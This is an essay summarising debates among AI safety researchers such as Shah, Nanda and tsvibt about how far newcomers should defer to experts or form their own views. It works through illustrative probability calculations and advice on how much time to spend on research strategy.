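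Shah's FAQ gives the example of Bob, who wants to enter the field and asks Alice, an expert, what would be most valuable to work on. She says it's probably the robustness of neural networks, which roughly means how reliably they behave in unfamiliar conditions. Alice has condensed a detailed picture of what could go wrong, and what might prevent it, into a word or two. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he'll probably improve a kind of robustness she didn't have in mind, and the result will be useless for alignment. Shah advises letting senior researchers suggest what to think about, but not what to believe. Bob should work out how solving robustness would reduce the risk before he starts.

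Suppose Bob does this and ends up preferring impact regularization, discouraging AI systems from having large side effects. Shah says that if Bob were betting on who was right, he should probably bet on Alice. But Bob has to choose a project. Shah gives him perhaps a 1% chance of making valuable progress on robustness, because Bob doesn't share Alice's model, and perhaps a 50% chance on impact regularization. Progress on robustness would have to be fifty times as valuable for the two projects to be equally worthwhile.

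These numbers are only illustrative, but with them Bob can respect Alice a lot and still not choose robustness. Suppose only one of the two areas matters, and success in the right one is worth the same whichever it is. Then Bob should choose robustness only if he is more than about 98% sure that Alice is right.

Shah's argument against following an expert is weaker when the expert can mentor the researcher. Shah added that he should probably edit the passage to say that Bob could carry out Alice's agenda if she were around to mentor him, and that this would probably do more good directly than either of the other options. If her help raised his chance of success on robustness from 1% to 25%, Bob would need to be only two-thirds sure that she was right.

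### Nanda's case for acting without an inside view

In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Nanda worried more about what this kind of advice does to people. He had heard that he needed to think for himself, and took it to mean that he had to work out alone, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research direction was best. Working on something because smart people endorsed it felt bad and low-status to him. He found this so stressful that he almost gave up on entering the field.

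Nanda got past it by trying the work. He took a year out, did three internships and asked the researchers he met how their work was supposed to help. One of them, at OpenAI, said he had started without clear views and formed them gradually. Nanda then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability without being sure it was his best option. A few months later he was still deferring on many points and didn't think this was holding him back much.

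Other newcomers struggled too. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a data scientist describes being unable, in 2022, to explain their own views on the subject to friends, and having a strange feeling almost every time they tried to understand it. When Shah asked what fraction of people trying to build inside views have such problems, Nanda guessed 40%, but warned that his sample was far from representative.

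Nanda considered four reasons to form an inside view. He was unconvinced that it would make his beliefs more accurate, since he could easily find smarter people who had thought about a question for longer and average their opinions. He agreed that independent thinkers help a community notice its mistakes, but wouldn't put more than 5% of his effort into that. The reasons that mattered most to him were the quality of his research and motivation, because he found it hard to work on something he didn't believe in.

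Suppose there are ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. Nanda says his all-things-considered view should put 10% credence (degree of belief) on each person's view, but he would get much more research done by picking one of them at random, fully adopting that person's views and working on their agenda.

The choice between splitting effort across agendas and backing one depends on how the value of work grows with effort. Suppose exactly one of ten agendas is right, and putting all of one's effort into it would be worth 1. Splitting effort equally guarantees that a tenth of it goes to the right agenda, while backing one at random gives a 10% chance that all of it does.

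| How value grows | Expected value of splitting ten ways | Expected value of backing one at random |
|---|---|---|
| With the square root of effort | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to effort | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With the square of effort | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Nanda's conclusion therefore depends on increasing returns to concentrating effort. That is a reasonable assumption for one person, since a five-year PhD split equally between ten agendas would leave six months for each, most of it spent learning the background. It's less reasonable for a whole field, because the hundredth person on an agenda probably adds less than the tenth. So individuals should usually specialise while funders spread their money. Nanda does think nearly every safety researcher with an idea for an agenda should get funding, even when he thinks the agenda is nonsense.

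Nanda suggests elsewhere in the post that people who defer should pick the agenda that suits them best, so the choice doesn't have to be random. If all ten agendas are equally likely to be right, someone who would be twice as productive on one of them doubles the expected value of their work by choosing it.

Rice's *Epistemic deference* distinguishes averaging the views of the people around you from deferring to one person. Nanda's newcomer averages views to decide what to believe and defers to one researcher to decide what to do. Keeping the two separate is important because someone who becomes certain that the chosen agenda is right will have trouble leaving it when evidence suggests it is wrong.

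### Where Shah and Nanda disagree

In a later post, Nanda called inside views overrated and said the obvious reason to form them was to have truer beliefs. Shah's comment replied to this post by quoting Nanda's earlier remarks about research quality. Nanda agreed that he had undersold this point, especially for people who want to become research leads.

Much of the disagreement arose because Shah and Nanda had different readers in mind. Shah had assumed the post was for researchers, but Nanda was also writing for people going into policy, operations and community building, who often felt the same pressure. Shah asked only that these people understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions. He had considered testing this by asking them to describe an experiment that would show an AI agent pursuing a convergent instrumental subgoal (something useful for almost any goal,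 such as acquiring resources). The description would need enough detail for a programmer to build the experiment today.

They also differed on how people form these views. Nanda advised readers not to be monks, and to learn by doing research and talking to lots of people. Shah replied that he had formed his views more or less by locking himself in his room for months and thinking. He also read a lot and talked with other junior students at CHAI, but he thought the research he did at the time was mostly irrelevant to his overall picture of the risk. He argued that working on a topic such as learning from human feedback gives someone a view of that topic, but that people can't just run experiments on AGI to find out how the whole problem fits together.

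Nanda accepted this as a sign that his own advice might not generalise. Both men were partly describing what suited them, but Shah's explanation also suggests when each method is likely to work. People learn well from practice when experiments give clear answers. For questions about systems that don't exist yet, they have to rely much more on argument, and a busy researcher can put off thinking the arguments through for a long time.

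Nanda's later post recommended breaking a large claim into smaller ones, then breaking those down too. Shah liked this as a way to measure someone's inside view, by seeing how far they can go before they have to defer. He was less sure it was a good way to build one, because a beginner's first breakdown will probably be bad. Even experienced people break down the reasons for working on AI safety differently. Beginners who try this should expect to redo it.

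Shah thought it was pretty reasonable to defer to others when choosing a research area and then form an inside view of only that area, though a broader view would help with the choice. But he couldn't immediately think of anyone without an inside view who was doing great independent safety research.

Rogers-Smith says that the more control people have over the direction of their work, the more they should invest in forming their own views, and this rule fits most cases. Alignment has few projects that are ready to pick up, so whoever sets the direction needs their own model of the problem. Research contributors need much less of a model. According to the guide, DeepMind was happy to talk to contributors who could do little more than explain instrumental subgoals. Someone hired on that basis would be trusting DeepMind to choose valuable research and couldn't lead any.

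### The case for deferring as little as possible

Some people think even this allows too much deference. One writer, who had talked one-to-one with roughly 75 people on AI safety and governance fellowships, thought a large fraction of them could not explain step by step why AI might be dangerous. Fellowships last eight to twelve weeks, mentors want progress on their own agendas, and a finished paper helps someone get a job more than a better understanding does. The writer argued that fellows can rely for a while on the recommendations of 80,000 Hours and large funders, but that deferring limits how much they can achieve, and that the most impactful researchers have built their own models of the problem.

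The claim about the best researchers has the same weakness as the claim that most research leads have PhDs. Successful researchers may have formed their own views because they were already good and had the freedom to do so. The writer based the description of fellows on informal conversations, mostly with people in governance, and felt less sure about technical researchers. The writer also granted that people often develop their best intuitions by doing research, and wanted more balance between doing research and forming one's own views.

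tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, goes further and tells readers to defer as little as possible. This doesn't mean ignoring everyone else. Researchers should study what others have learned while continuing to doubt the background assumptions that decide what they go on to investigate. The danger is that people leave those assumptions alone for years, until their whole research life depends on them. tsvibt also warns against reaching for an easy objection such as "alignment to what?" as a way to avoid hearing what someone in the field is trying to teach.

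The post recommends a lot of practice at inventing complete proposals for safe AGI and then finding out why they fail. It suggests starting with five. tsvibt says beginners who work only on components won't notice when a proposal has merely moved the hard part elsewhere.

tsvibt bases this advice on the assumption that alignment is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done and that nobody is close to knowing how to find a solution. Shah is much more optimistic. According to Wiblin, Shah expects safety research to largely keep pace even if AI begins to speed up its own development, and is more worried that governance won't.

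The ten-researcher example assumes that one of the ten is right. If there is only a 10% chance that any of them is, backing one at random has a 1% chance of success, and someone with a 2% chance of finding a better agenda should look for it. Shah is more hopeful and thinks existing agendas have a good chance of helping, so a newcomer loses less by joining one. But pessimism alone doesn't justify the search, because a particular newcomer's chance of finding something better may be far below 1%.

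tsvibt and Nanda are also advising different people. tsvibt says the guide isn't for anyone who mainly wants a job, and doesn't especially recommend that anyone attempt the core problem, because stopping research that makes AI more capable is more important. Nanda was reassuring people who might otherwise give up, including some who would never do research. An engineer on an established safety team could follow Nanda while someone planning ten years of independent theoretical work follows tsvibt, and both could be right about deference.

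Newcomers have to decide how hard alignment is before they know enough to judge, so at first they can only defer on that question too. They can still choose work that would be useful under more than one answer, and revisit the question before making a commitment that is hard to undo.

### How much time to give strategy

Alignment strategy is the question of which kinds of work would most reduce the risks from AI. Nanda suggests spending maybe 10% of one's time on this kind of high-level thinking over the long term, and more early on, when there are major career decisions to make.

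It makes sense for a student to bunch those hours together. Rogers-Smith thought people didn't need strong views while learning machine learning or engineering, but should have thought about alignment pretty carefully by the time they choose what to study in a PhD. A student could spend an hour or two a week on it at first, then several full weeks before choosing a topic or supervisor. Nanda recommends spending an hour writing out the case for working on AI safety, along with every objection the student can think of. The points where the student gets stuck are good topics to read about first.

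Contributors can usually spend less than 10% of their time forming their own views, provided they trust the person who sets the agenda and have some reason for that trust. An hour or two a week is enough to follow the main arguments against their team's approach. They should spend more when they are thinking of changing jobs, because choosing a job means choosing a research direction, even if they never choose their own projects.

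For a lead, 10% looks like a minimum. A lead who picks the wrong direction wastes other people's time too, so a month of thinking is worth it before a two-year project with five people, which will take 120 person-months.

People who defer on strategy should be careful about whom they defer to. Nanda suggests asking how much feedback someone gets from the world, and whether they would find out if they were wrong. Researchers soon notice when their experiments keep failing, but they may not find out for years that they were wrong about how governments will react to AI. *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes* adds that strategy requires expertise in several other fields, and that most researchers weren't selected for this expertise. It also warns that people's opinions often reflect those of whoever they talk to most. Shah's worry about governance is worth hearing,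 but his record in alignment research is weaker evidence for it than for his views on how to train a model safely.

Agreement among researchers can also be misleading. Nanda describes how he might work on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob then sees two people who believe in it and joins them, and Charlie sees three, though only Alice has examined the question. Clarke, in *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*, suspected a similar problem in a survey about whom people defer to, because some of the people named were probably deferring to others on the list.

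*The problem of graceful deference* recommends saying openly when one is deferring, and to whom. If someone says they expect AGI soon mainly because one well-known researcher does, listeners can check what that researcher thinks and why, and won't count the same opinion twice.
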